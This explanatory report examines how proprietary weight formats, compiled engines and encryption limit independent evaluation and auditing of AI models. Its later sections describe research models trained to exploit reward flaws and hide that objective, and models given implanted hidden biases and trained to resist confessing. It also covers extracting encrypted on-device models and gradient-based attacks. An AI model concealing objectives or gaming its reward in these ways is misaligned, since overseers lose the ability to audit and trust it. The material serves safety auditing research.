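# Proprietary model weight formats and the limits they place on independent evaluation, replication and safety auditing

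## What is a model weight format, and what makes one proprietary?

A model weight format is a way of storing a trained AI model's weights in a file so that software can load them and run the model. Weights are numbers that start out more or less random. Training software adjusts them in a very large number of small steps until the model's outputs fit the training data, so they contain whatever the model has learned. A working model also needs an architecture, the sequence of operations that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the weights and architecture together determine what the model computes.

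Outside the developer's company, a safety researcher may want a model's weights to look inside it, a scientist may want them to repeat an experiment, and an auditor may need them to check that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. Whether they can do so depends partly on the format of the weight file and partly on whether the developer releases the file at all. The word "proprietary" covers both restrictive formats and unreleased files, although the two call for different remedies.

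### From training checkpoint to product

During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. A checkpoint often also holds values used only for training. The specification of ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, lists momentum, a running record of recent adjustments, as one of these values. A developer who wants to release or sell the model usually removes them and keeps the weights.

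The developer then picks a weight container, which is the file format that holds the weights, and a number format, which sets how many bits encode each weight. The two choices are largely separate, since one container can usually hold several number formats. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, rounds them.

Some developers go further and translate the model into a compiled engine, a set of instructions for particular hardware and software. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes one example, a GPU-specific "plan file". A developer can also encrypt the file so that only software with the right key can load it.

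In *SODA*, Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023) sorted the ways of putting a model on a user's device into two groups. In the first, the app includes the model as an ordinary file, so anyone who can open the app's bundle can load the weights and architecture with standard tools. In the second, the app maker builds the model into the program's binary, encrypts the file, puts access controls on it or relies on protections in the device's firmware, so the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

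Finally, the developer can offer a hosted service, keeping the weights on servers it controls while customers send inputs and receive outputs over the internet. The file on the server may well be in an ordinary documented container, but customers cannot tell, and it makes no difference to them. A single company may use several routes. Apple's third generation of foundation models, for example, has two models for the user's device and three for servers.

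### Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX

Anyone can look up the layout of these three formats. They differ in how much of the model they carry.

Safetensors began at Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of models. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first 8 bytes of a file give the size of a header. The plain-text header lists the name, number format and shape of every tensor (an array of weights), and where its data begin and end. The raw data follow without gaps. For example, a 16-bit tensor of shape 1 × 16 × 256 has 4,096 weights, so its entry points to 8,192 bytes of data.

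Safetensors was invented as a format that cannot hold program code. Researchers used to exchange weights mostly in pickle, a Python format that can run arbitrary code on loading, so opening a stranger's model could mean running malware. Safetensors is now the default in Hugging Face's library. The company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) records the transfer of the format's trademark, repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, so no single company controls the layout any more. A safetensors file lists the name and shape of each tensor but does not include the model's architecture, so using the weights requires separate code.

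GGUF is a file format for GGML, a software library for running models. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts everything needed to load a model in one file: metadata, a list of tensors and the tensor data. The metadata include the name of the architecture (such as "llama" or "falcon"), which the loading program must already support. GGUF files often hold quantised weights, and the permitted number formats range from 64 bits down to nominally 1 or 2 bits. The stored values may therefore differ from the original model's, and under the specification whoever writes the file should record such differences.

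ONNX files describe a model most fully, because they contain its computation as well as its learned weights. They represent the computation as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, with named connections between them. The weights are stored as "initializers", which Microsoft describes as constant tensors embedded in the file. The specification does not prescribe how software executes the graph, so one vendor may interpret it step by step, another may translate it into machine code, and a third may build hardware for it.

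### What quantisation removes

Good documentation lets a reader decode a file, but it cannot restore precision lost when the weights were rounded to a smaller number format. A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, but 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits per weight, which is far easier to fit on a phone.

A weight stored in two bits can take only four values. Apple (2025) chose the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for its on-device model and multiplied them by a scale. With a scale of 0.4, the available values are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If training produced a weight of 0.37, the software would store it as 0.2, the nearest available value.

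Apple gives the rule as a formula, in which *w* is the original weight, *s* the scale, *z* an offset, and "clamp" forces the result into the permitted range:

stored value = *s* × (clamp(round(*w*/*s* + *z*)) − *z*)

An offset of 0.5 and whole numbers from −1 to 2 produce the four levels above. In the example, 0.37 ÷ 0.4 is 0.925, and adding 0.5 gives 1.425, which rounds to 1. Subtracting the offset leaves 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2.

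Any weight between 0 and 0.4 ends up at the same 0.2. Someone who reads the file finds a 0.2 and cannot tell whether the original was 0.03, 0.37 or 0.2 exactly. Sixteen-bit storage rounds too, but on a much finer grid: in the standard half-precision format, neighbouring values around 0.37 lie about 0.00024 apart. (A real file of this kind comes out somewhat larger than 0.75 gigabytes. Apple keeps one part of the model, the embedding table that turns pieces of text into numbers, at 4 bits, and adds small extra sets of weights to recover quality.)

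If a product runs on 2-bit weights, an evaluator can test it with the 2-bit file and lose nothing. But anyone who wants to study the model as the developer trained it, or to check a result the developer obtained at 16 bits, needs the earlier checkpoint. Reverse engineering the 2-bit file can't recover that checkpoint, so it has to come from someone who kept a copy. Apart from this loss of precision, a 2-bit GGUF file is as open as a 16-bit one, so quantisation is not a form of secrecy.

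### Four senses of "proprietary"

A model file can be proprietary in at least four ways, and each leaves an outsider short of something different.

| What is closed | What the outsider lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The layout has no public documentation | Knowledge of which bytes encode which weights | A specification, or successful reverse engineering |
| The runtime, the software that executes the file, is closed | The source code, and with it a view of the steps between input and output | The source code, or the same weights in a file that open software can run |
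| The file is encrypted | The key | The key, or an unencrypted copy |
| The licence restricts use | Permission | Other terms, or a legal exception |

Closed weight formats and closed-source software often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, an ONNX file has a public layout, but a vendor can still run it on closed-source software.

A documented container can likewise hold restricted weights. GGUF and ONNX both have optional metadata fields for the licence. A GGUF file may carry a licence expression such as "MIT OR Apache-2.0", and an ONNX file may carry a licence name or a web link. These fields are only text and don't affect the layout of the weights. A company can publish a model as a GGUF file on terms that prohibit commercial use, or sell the file to a few customers under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who has the file can read every weight in it, but the terms legally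 restrict what they may do with it.

Openly published weights can also end up in a proprietary format. A manufacturer can download them, compile them for one type of chip and include only the compiled engine in its product. The buyer then has a file with an undocumented layout, even though the original weights are public. The buyer can examine the public weights instead if they can establish that the engine was compiled from them. However, the manufacturer may have trained the model further before compiling it, in which case the public weights would differ from those in the product.

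### What outsiders do with a model, and what access they need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any work that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Counting how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests is one example.

Replication means repeating someone else's evaluation or experiment on the same model, under the same conditions, to see whether the result holds. The model must therefore still be available to the second team, perhaps years later.

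An audit is broader than an evaluation. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The audit may include evaluations, interviews and a review of internal documents.

The literature classifies access by how much of a system an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs and see outputs but not the internals. Brundage and colleagues say this is typical of current third-party evaluations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

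Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as reasoning traces (the intermediate text that some models produce before an answer) or token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate, but the user ordinarily sees only the token that the software picked. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can tell a refusal that was almost certain from one that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

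White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients, and usually to fine-tune (further train) the model. Activations are the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer trained and deployed the model, such as its methods, code, documentation, data and internal evaluation findings. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to interview staff, which fits under outside-the-box access because the interviews concern the developer's work rather than the model itself.

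Definitions of white-box access vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code, while Casper's group classes them as "outside-the-box" access. The second definition suits questions about formats better, because a developer can share its records while withholding the weights, or publish the weights while revealing little about how it made them.

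Access is also different from possession. An evaluator working on the developer's computers can have full white-box access without taking away a copy. Someone whose phone stores an encrypted model has every byte of it but only black-box access.

### Establishing which model is running

Auditors need to know that the model they are testing is the one the claims are about. The simplest tool for checking this is a hash, a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits for a file of any size. If a developer publishes the hash of its weight file, anyone who later receives a file can compute its hash and check whether the two files are identical. This method can't confirm that files in different formats contain the same weights, because converting a model from safetensors to GGUF changes the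 hash even if every weight stays the same.

A hash helps only someone who can compute it on the file or who trusts the person who did. When the model runs on another party's machine, hardware can replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. A developer could send encrypted weights to one on a customer's computer, and an evaluator could put confidential test questions in one on the developer's computer.

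Attestation lets someone check remotely what such an area contains. The hardware hashes the code it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and the person checking verifies the signature. The signed hash identifies the running model only if the hardware also hashed the weights. Even then, it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

### Where the format is the obstacle, and where it is not

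Most debate about safety testing concerns frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. For most frontier models, the developer withholds the weights and sells access to a hosted service, so the format hardly matters. If such a developer switched from a private format to safetensors, outside evaluators would have the same access as before. The developer's decision to withhold the weights limits their access, and the remedies are contracts, laws, and technical arrangements that let evaluators work on the weights without receiving them.

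A proprietary format mainly limits outsiders when the model is distributed to phones, laptops and cars or to a customer's own data centre. The outsider then already has the file, and would gain white-box access with a specification, a key or a readable copy. A closed-weight model is one whose weights outsiders cannot obtain in readable form, so the term covers both a model that sits encrypted on a hundred million phones and one that has never left its developer's servers.

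## How do compiled engines and encrypted packages keep outsiders from reading a model?

Compiled engines and encrypted packages both put a model on the customer's machine in a form the customer can't easily read. Developers compile a model to make it run faster, with the loss of readability as a side effect, but they encrypt it to stop anyone from copying it. If an evaluator asks for a readable copy, a developer who only wanted speed may be willing to share the uncompiled file, while one who encrypted the model has already decided against sharing it.

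### How TensorRT builds an engine

TensorRT is NVIDIA's tool for compiling trained models into programs for its GPUs. It starts from a network definition, which describes the model's layers, connections and weights. Developers often load this definition from an ONNX file. At this stage, a person could still read the whole model.

A program called the builder then rewrites the model. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, the builder removes computations that don't affect the result, calculates constant parts in advance, and reorders and combines operations so that they run more efficiently on the GPU.

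Combining operations can change the stored weights. NVIDIA gives the example of a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the result using values fixed during training. For a single weight *w* and input *x*, the two layers compute:

*u* = *w* × *x* + *b*

*y* = *g* × (*u* − *m*)/*s* + *h*

Here *m* and *s* are an average and a spread recorded during training, and *b*, *g* and *h* are learned values. Substituting the first line into the second gives:

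*y* = (*g* × *w*/*s*) × *x* + *g* × (*b* − *m*)/*s* + *h*

One merged weight and one merged offset replace six numbers. Suppose *w* is 0.8, *b* is 0.1, *g* is 1.5, *m* is 0.3, *s* is 2 and *h* is 0.05. The merged weight is 0.6 and the merged offset is −0.1. An input of 1 produces 0.5 both before and after the merge. The model behaves as before, apart from tiny rounding differences, but someone who finds the 0.6 can't tell that the original weight was 0.8 or that there were two layers.

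Next, the builder chooses a GPU routine, or kernel, for each layer. Several are usually available, and they may require different data layouts, so the builder times them on the GPU itself and looks for the combination with the lowest total running time, including the time spent converting data between layouts. It skips any kernel that needs more working memory than the developer has allowed. The search can take minutes or longer, and its outcome depends on the machine and the settings as well as the model.

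### What the plan file contains and where it runs

The builder saves the engine as a plan file. According to NVIDIA, the file contains the model's graph, the compiled GPU routines, pointers to plugins (extra code for operations that TensorRT doesn't provide) and other data needed to run the engine. It also holds almost all the weights, so its size is close to the GPU memory they take up.

A developer can also build a stripped plan, which leaves out weights. These have to be supplied separately before the engine can run properly, so an auditor can't use a hash of the stripped plan to establish which weights the product uses.

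TensorRT checks the plan against the machine before loading it. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* describes the default rules and how developers can relax them. In the table, "compute capability" is the number NVIDIA uses to identify a GPU's generation and features.

| What must match | Default rule | What the developer can allow instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT version | Same major, minor, patch and build number | Later versions, such as a version 10 engine on version 11 | The engine may run more slowly |
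| GPU | Same compute capability | Any GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher | The builder leaves out routines that only some chips support, so the engine may run more slowly |
| Operating system and processor type | Same as on the build machine | An engine built on Linux for use on Windows | Performance may differ, and the engine won't run on the system that built it |

A TensorRT engine built on one GPU will usually run on another of the same architecture with only a small loss of speed. NVIDIA gives the example of an engine built on an RTX 4080 and run on an RTX 4090. If the GPUs differ in details such as cache size, TensorRT issues a warning and continues.

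The developer has to choose the compatibility options before building the engine, and an evaluator who receives a finished engine can't add them. The current version of NVIDIA's TensorRT, 11.5.0, won't load an engine built with default settings under 11.4.1, so the evaluator has to find and install the older release. An engine from a few years ago may also need an older GPU.

Compiled engines from cars and robots are even harder to test because the option that lets an engine run on other types of GPU isn't available on DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's system for vehicles, or on JetPack, its software for small embedded computers. An auditor will probably need the same kind of in-car computer to test a compiled engine from a car.

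### What an auditor can and can't do with a plan

An auditor who has a compiled engine and a machine that can run it has black-box access to the model. They can send it as many queries as they like without the developer seeing them, which is an advantage over a hosted service.

Auditors can't get gradients from a TensorRT engine, because TensorRT builds engines only for computing outputs from new inputs. Fine-tuning needs gradients, so they can't test how easily further training would remove the model's safeguards.

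Activations are also hard to get at. To save memory, NVIDIA's engines can store values from different stages of the computation in the same block of GPU memory, so later results overwrite earlier ones. To see an intermediate value, an auditor needs an engine that the developer built to return it. Even then, compilation may have merged the layer the auditor wants to examine with other layers.

NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code on both the GPU and its host computer. "The file format has no sandbox," the company adds, meaning that nothing confines the code to a restricted area. A malicious engine could in principle read the auditor's files or tamper with the test results, a risk that safetensors files don't pose.

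By default, a version-compatible plan includes part of TensorRT's own software, which runs inside the user's program. NVIDIA requires the user to turn on a setting to confirm that they trust the plan. Other plans also contain compiled GPU routines, so leaving the setting off doesn't make them safe.

NVIDIA advises people to load only engines they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel. Auditors can't easily build the engine themselves, because they are examining somebody else's product. An authenticated channel proves who sent the file, which helps against tampering in transit but not if the auditor distrusts the sender. A cautious auditor would load the engine on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it.

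Access to the model file that the developer gave to the builder would remedy all these losses. That file has the original layers, works with ordinary research software and can be in a format that is safe to load. The auditor would still need to check that the engine came from it. Rebuilding the engine and comparing hashes may not work, because the builder chooses routines by timing them and may choose differently the second time. Comparing the outputs of the file and the engine on the same inputs is more practical, although agreement on a sample doesn't prove that they agree on all inputs.

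### Where the key to an encrypted package sits

How well encryption protects a model depends on where the developer keeps the key and what happens to the weights after decryption.

A phone app that has to work offline must have everything needed to run its model on the phone, including some way of getting the decryption key. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined how Android apps protect their models. Many of the apps used face recognition or document scanning software from specialist suppliers. In some of these products, the supplier's code checks the app's licence and then decrypts the model. App developers usually left the licence file unprotected in the app. The team found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies.

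Suppliers had a lot of money at stake. At the time, one of them, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline.

Ordinary software can't compute with encrypted weights, so the app decrypts the model when loading it and keeps the unencrypted weights in the phone's memory. In the apps that Sun and colleagues examined, encryption protected the file in storage and during download, but not while the model was running. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this because it allows computation on encrypted data. But *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), says it may be impractical on devices with limited computing power.

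Some developers added further layers. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well. A malware detector left its model file readable but encrypted the description of the inputs, which had more than a thousand features. Someone could read every weight in that file and still not know what to feed the model, so readable weights aren't always enough for an evaluation.

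A trusted execution environment can protect weights while a model runs, but on phones it has been difficult to use the GPU efficiently from inside one, so it isn't a simple solution for many apps. In the 2020 study, 797 of the 1,468 apps with on-device models (54%) used the GPU to speed up their computations.

Researchers often get round this by splitting the model. One part runs on fast hardware outside the trusted area, and a smaller part inside holds the secrets. TBNet, one of the designs that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, starts with two identical copies of a model. Training prunes the outside copy until it is of little use to a thief, while the inside copy combines the results from both to produce the answer. An evaluator who obtained the outside copy would be testing a deliberately weakened model, so the results wouldn't apply to the product.

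### Releasing the key only to approved software

In a data centre, the developer can withhold the key until the customer's machine passes a check. This is useful for a company that wants to run a closed-weight model on its own computers, for example because it can't send confidential data to an outside service.

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer inside a trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between the model provider and the platform operator, who runs the hardware. With the requirements in NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities*, the process goes as follows:

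1. The provider builds and signs a guest image, which contains the software that the virtual machine will start with. It encrypts the model and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may have the key.
2. The provider places the key and the policy in a key management service on the operator's premises.
3. The operator configures the machine, switches the GPU to its confidential mode and starts the virtual machine from the provider's image.
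4. The hardware produces attestation evidence about the processor, GPU, guest image, launch settings and firmware. The evidence has to include a fresh number chosen by the verifier, so that nobody can reuse evidence from an earlier, honest start.
5. If the evidence matches the policy, the service releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area. If anything doesn't match, the key stays where it is.

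The customer doesn't get to see the key, even when the key management service is in the customer's own building. NVIDIA requires the system to keep keys out of any storage the host computer can read, and to keep the model encrypted whenever it is outside the virtual machine.

Suppose an evaluator adds a small program to record the model's activations. This changes the guest image and therefore the hash in the attestation evidence. The evidence no longer matches the policy, so the service withholds the key. Even an evaluator who owns the machine and fully controls its operating system may be unable to look inside the model.

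The provider could solve this by approving a second image that contains the evaluator's program, which is the idea behind running audits inside trusted execution environments. The encryption enforces a restriction set by the provider's policy, and the provider can change that policy without changing the weight format.

The system has to log attestations and key releases, but must not log prompts, responses, weights or customer data. An auditor might also use these logs to check which software image received the key and when, but not how the model behaved afterwards.

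These pages describe what a system should do but don't report tests of whether it succeeds. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that isolation makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways around it.

### How much protection the formats have given

The best evidence on how well these formats protect a model comes from phone apps, where researchers can collect large samples. A good share of the models they found had no protection.

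Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with on-device models. Of those apps, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with on-device models protected them, compared with 66% of those from 360 Mobile Assistant, the Chinese store that supplied the largest of the three samples. The team counted a model as protected if the bytes in its file looked almost perfectly random, as encrypted data do, so a model that the developer had only obfuscated counted as unprotected.

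The researchers then analysed 82 apps with apparently encrypted models to see whether a fairly simple tool could recover the weights. They got the model to run in 29 apps and recovered it in 18 of those (62%, although the paper gives 66%). In many of the other apps they couldn't run the model, for instance because registration required a local bank account, so the encryption in those apps went untested. Because suppliers sell the same model to many customers, the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

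The paper presents its results as a lower bound, since a more skilled attacker could do better, but I'm wary of treating the 62% as one.

The team prioritized apps whose models looked easy to extract and set aside two hours for each, so the apps it tested were probably easier than average. The models were also small, between 60 kilobytes and 20 megabytes, and the study is six years old.

Later studies in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues report similarly mixed results. In one, researchers analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Their simplest approach, which looked only at the app package, succeeded for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones. More advanced techniques worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. In another study, researchers built a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). Reusing a model means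 running it on new inputs, which gives black-box access but doesn't necessarily make the weights readable.

Compilation alone has been a weak barrier. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied TensorFlow Lite, a widely used format for running models on phones. Its layout is public, so anyone can read the weights in an unencrypted file. But the software that runs these models provides no gradients or intermediate results, so researchers had mostly treated them as black boxes.

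The team searched 173,905 Google Play apps and obtained 244 TensorFlow Lite models. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them (6.6%) to PyTorch, the standard research software, which does provide gradients. The team's own tool converted 226 (92.6%). The other 18 used custom operations that it couldn't translate. On nine image classifiers, the converted model's accuracy stayed within 1.36 percentage points of the original's. The obstacle in this case was the lack of a suitable conversion tool, and the team's tool made most of the models available for white-box testing.

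The study also measured how much white-box access helps an attacker. An adversarial attack changes an image very slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to calculate which changes will increase its error most. If the gradients aren't available, the attacker can work out the changes on a similar public model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also fool the target.

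In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that white-box attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for "regular" black-box techniques. Both figures appear in the 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, but the white-box figure is for changes of size 0.01 and the black-box figure is for changes a hundred times larger. Zhou and colleagues state this difference in their abstract, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues omit it. The table below compares attacks of equal size, using the same attack method for three of the nine models.

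| Size of change | ImageNet classifier: converted model / surrogate | Plant classifier: converted model / surrogate | Skin cancer classifier: converted model / surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.03% / 4.56% | 72.31% / 2.64% | 1.91% / 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.14% / 5.62% | 80.40% / 19.59% | 20.58% / 0.31% |
| 1.0 | 99.65% / 10.23% | 99.92% / 41.40% | 100% / 3.02% |

A fair comparison for the ImageNet model is therefore 89.03% against 4.56%, or 99.65% against 10.23%. Both gaps are larger than the one in the review. But the often-quoted 89.03% comes from the model that was easiest to fool with tiny changes. The same attack, with changes of the same size, fooled the skin cancer classifier less than 2% of the time.

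The "black-box" figures also cover only attacks built on a surrogate model and then transferred to the target. Other black-box attacks query the target many times and use its outputs to refine the attack, which can work much better. The review lists one against a malware detector that succeeded 99.12% of the time with an average of 77 queries. The comparison therefore shows that surrogates are a poor substitute for gradients, but it doesn't show that black-box testing is weak in general.

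The skin cancer result is still worrying for evaluators. Someone who tested that model only with a surrogate would have seen 3% of attacks succeed at the largest size and might have called it robust, even though an attacker with the converted model could fool it every time.

Models compiled for speed can be recovered too. The review describes a study in which researchers recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy from the output of TVM, an open-source compiler that merges layers much as TensorRT does. We can't tell from this how well TensorRT plans would resist recovery. The review's success rates are also hard to compare, because some count apps, some count models and some count images, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. The 17 attack studies mostly deal with small models such as image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about large language models in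 trusted hardware.

Even so, people willing to break encryption on phones have often succeeded. Some laws restrict breaking encryption, so an evaluator who wants to stay within the law may not be able to do the same. An encrypted package can therefore block a lawful audit without preventing theft.

### Apple's models on the device and on the server

Users reach Apple's on-device model through operating system features. For requests that need a larger model, Apple runs a service called Private Cloud Compute, which it says never stores users' data.

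In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out which model handles which task in macOS 15.4. The on-device model proofread and rewrote text, while requests for summaries, lists and tables went to the server. The system chooses the model without telling the user and has no setting to use only the local one. An evaluator testing Apple's writing tools therefore has to find out which model wrote each answer before drawing conclusions about either.

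Apple gives outsiders a fair amount of material for checking its privacy claims, including the compiled software that runs on its servers, part of the source code and a research environment for running that software. Attestation lets them check that the servers are running the published compiled software. But outsiders can't compile the source code into an identical program, so they can't easily confirm that it matches what Apple runs. Dittmar and colleagues found one apparent mismatch, in which the servers skipped a signature check that appears in the source code. Apple acknowledged the team's reports and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the checks.

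Claims about the model's quality are harder to check. Private Cloud Compute has no public programming interface, and before this study only Apple had published benchmark results for its server model. The team ran two standard tests on the model between December 2025 and early March 2026. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options. Apple limits the number of requests, so the researchers used only English questions and a few fixed ways of asking them. They also repeated some requests to check that the model hadn't changed during the study.

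The model's score depended heavily on how they prompted it. When they first showed it five sample questions with answers, as Apple had done for its 2024 results, it scored noticeably below Apple's figures on MMLU. When they gave no examples but asked it to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's published 2024 and 2025 figures. On both tests, it was well behind the leading models.

The tests also revealed problems that a single score would not show. On MMLU-Pro questions about engineering, physics and chemistry, the model tended to reason endlessly, give a garbled answer or give none. When it got stuck in a loop, the typical wait was about 22 seconds. In a separate test, the researchers gave it identical CVs under names associated with different demographic groups. The model declined to choose between them, and when forced to, it always picked the first one on the list.

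Dittmar and colleagues suggest that the two sets of MMLU scores may differ because the two sides used different test versions, settings or prompts, or because Apple benchmarked a slightly different model from the one it runs. Given these possibilities, the gap doesn't show that Apple exaggerated. Dittmar and colleagues think settings are the most likely cause, but they can't tell from outside. Apple didn't say how it prompted the model for its 2025 figures. It could clear up much of the uncertainty without releasing any weights by publishing its prompts and settings, naming the exact model it tested and letting researchers send that model questions.

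## What can an evaluator not find out without readable weights?

An evaluator who can only send queries can prove with one example that a model does something harmful, but can't prove that it never does, because nobody can try every input.

An evaluator can use random queries to estimate an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but can't rule out rare failures. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random queries all miss the fault is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. With 10,000 queries and a failure rate of 0.03%, that chance is about 5%. So after 10,000 good answers, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures a day on a service that answers a million prompts a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use, but someone who has planted a secret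 trigger in the model, or is searching for a weak spot, doesn't choose prompts at random.

Much of the debate about access goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues. Until then, as far as is publicly known, outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and a few documents, such as model cards. They argued that auditors with white-box access, which includes the weights, could run stronger attacks on a model, interpret its inner workings and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data and internal documentation, would let auditors trace faults to the developer's decisions, they argued.

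### The argument for looking inside

An attacker can use gradients to find small changes to an image that will make a classifier fail. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by small amounts. Attackers with white-box access can still use gradients to shortlist promising word changes and then test them. They can also alter the activations directly, since these vary continuously, and check whether the model starts to misbehave.

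Some of the prompts these methods produce look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. An evaluator without weights can develop such prompts on an open model, and several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were made this way. But transferred attacks can fail even when the target model is fragile, as they did on the skin cancer classifier that Zhou and colleagues tested. Casper's group concedes that black-box methods, including prompts written by people, are competitive against language models, but claims that they find different failures from methods that use the weights.

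Interpreting a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can compare answers to many pairs of prompts and report that no difference has turned up so far. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's stated politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't encode the information it would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than finding no difference in the answers, though a better classifier might succeed where a simple one failed.

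Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model is able to answer. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of the refusals. An evaluator who does this learns what the model could do for someone who stole or downloaded the weights, or who used a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that queries are still valuable because the results show how the system behaves in practice and the same test works on any architecture. A strange pattern in a model's activations, by contrast, matters to a user only if it affects an output.

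### What no weight file contains

Auditors need outside-the-box access to learn how the developer chose the training data, who rated the model's answers and which problems its own testers found, because a readable weight file doesn't show any of these.

Casper's group describes several uses for information about how a model was developed. If an auditor learns that the people who rated the model's answers weren't representative of its users, they know which social biases to test for. If the developer shares its internal test results, the auditor can spend their time on other risks. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that the people who compiled the data had overlooked. Testing the finished model might have hinted at the problem, but it wouldn't have identified the files to remove.

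The developer's code and settings also save an auditor time. Fine-tuning a large model well can depend on settings that the developer spent weeks or months finding. An auditor who receives only the weights may fine-tune the model badly and underestimate what it can do.

### Finding hidden behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In one such test at Anthropic, Marks and co-workers (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, the score that guides training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

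The game involved only one model and four teams, too few to measure how much each kind of access contributed. Two of the techniques used in it work without weights. In one, the evaluator prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the evaluator gives it plain text to continue, without the usual chat formatting. These techniques can work because a model that has learned to conceal information in its replies as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user or continuing plain text.

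AuditBench repeats this kind of game on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and implanted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents that described it. The team then used one of two methods to train the copy to resist confessing. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each stage produced 56 models.

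The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It always had an ordinary chat interface and usually one other tool. It succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned the answers in bulk:

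- 58.0% with text completion
- 53.2% with sampling of the user's next message
- 51.6% with prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with words the auditor chooses

The white-box tools did less well. They included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can try to label, and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations to change the model's behaviour. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, they lowered it by more than 3 percentage points. Steering towards honesty cut success to 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

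White-box tools helped in some cases but not in others. One model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. These internal tools helped a great deal, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. When the agent had this model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

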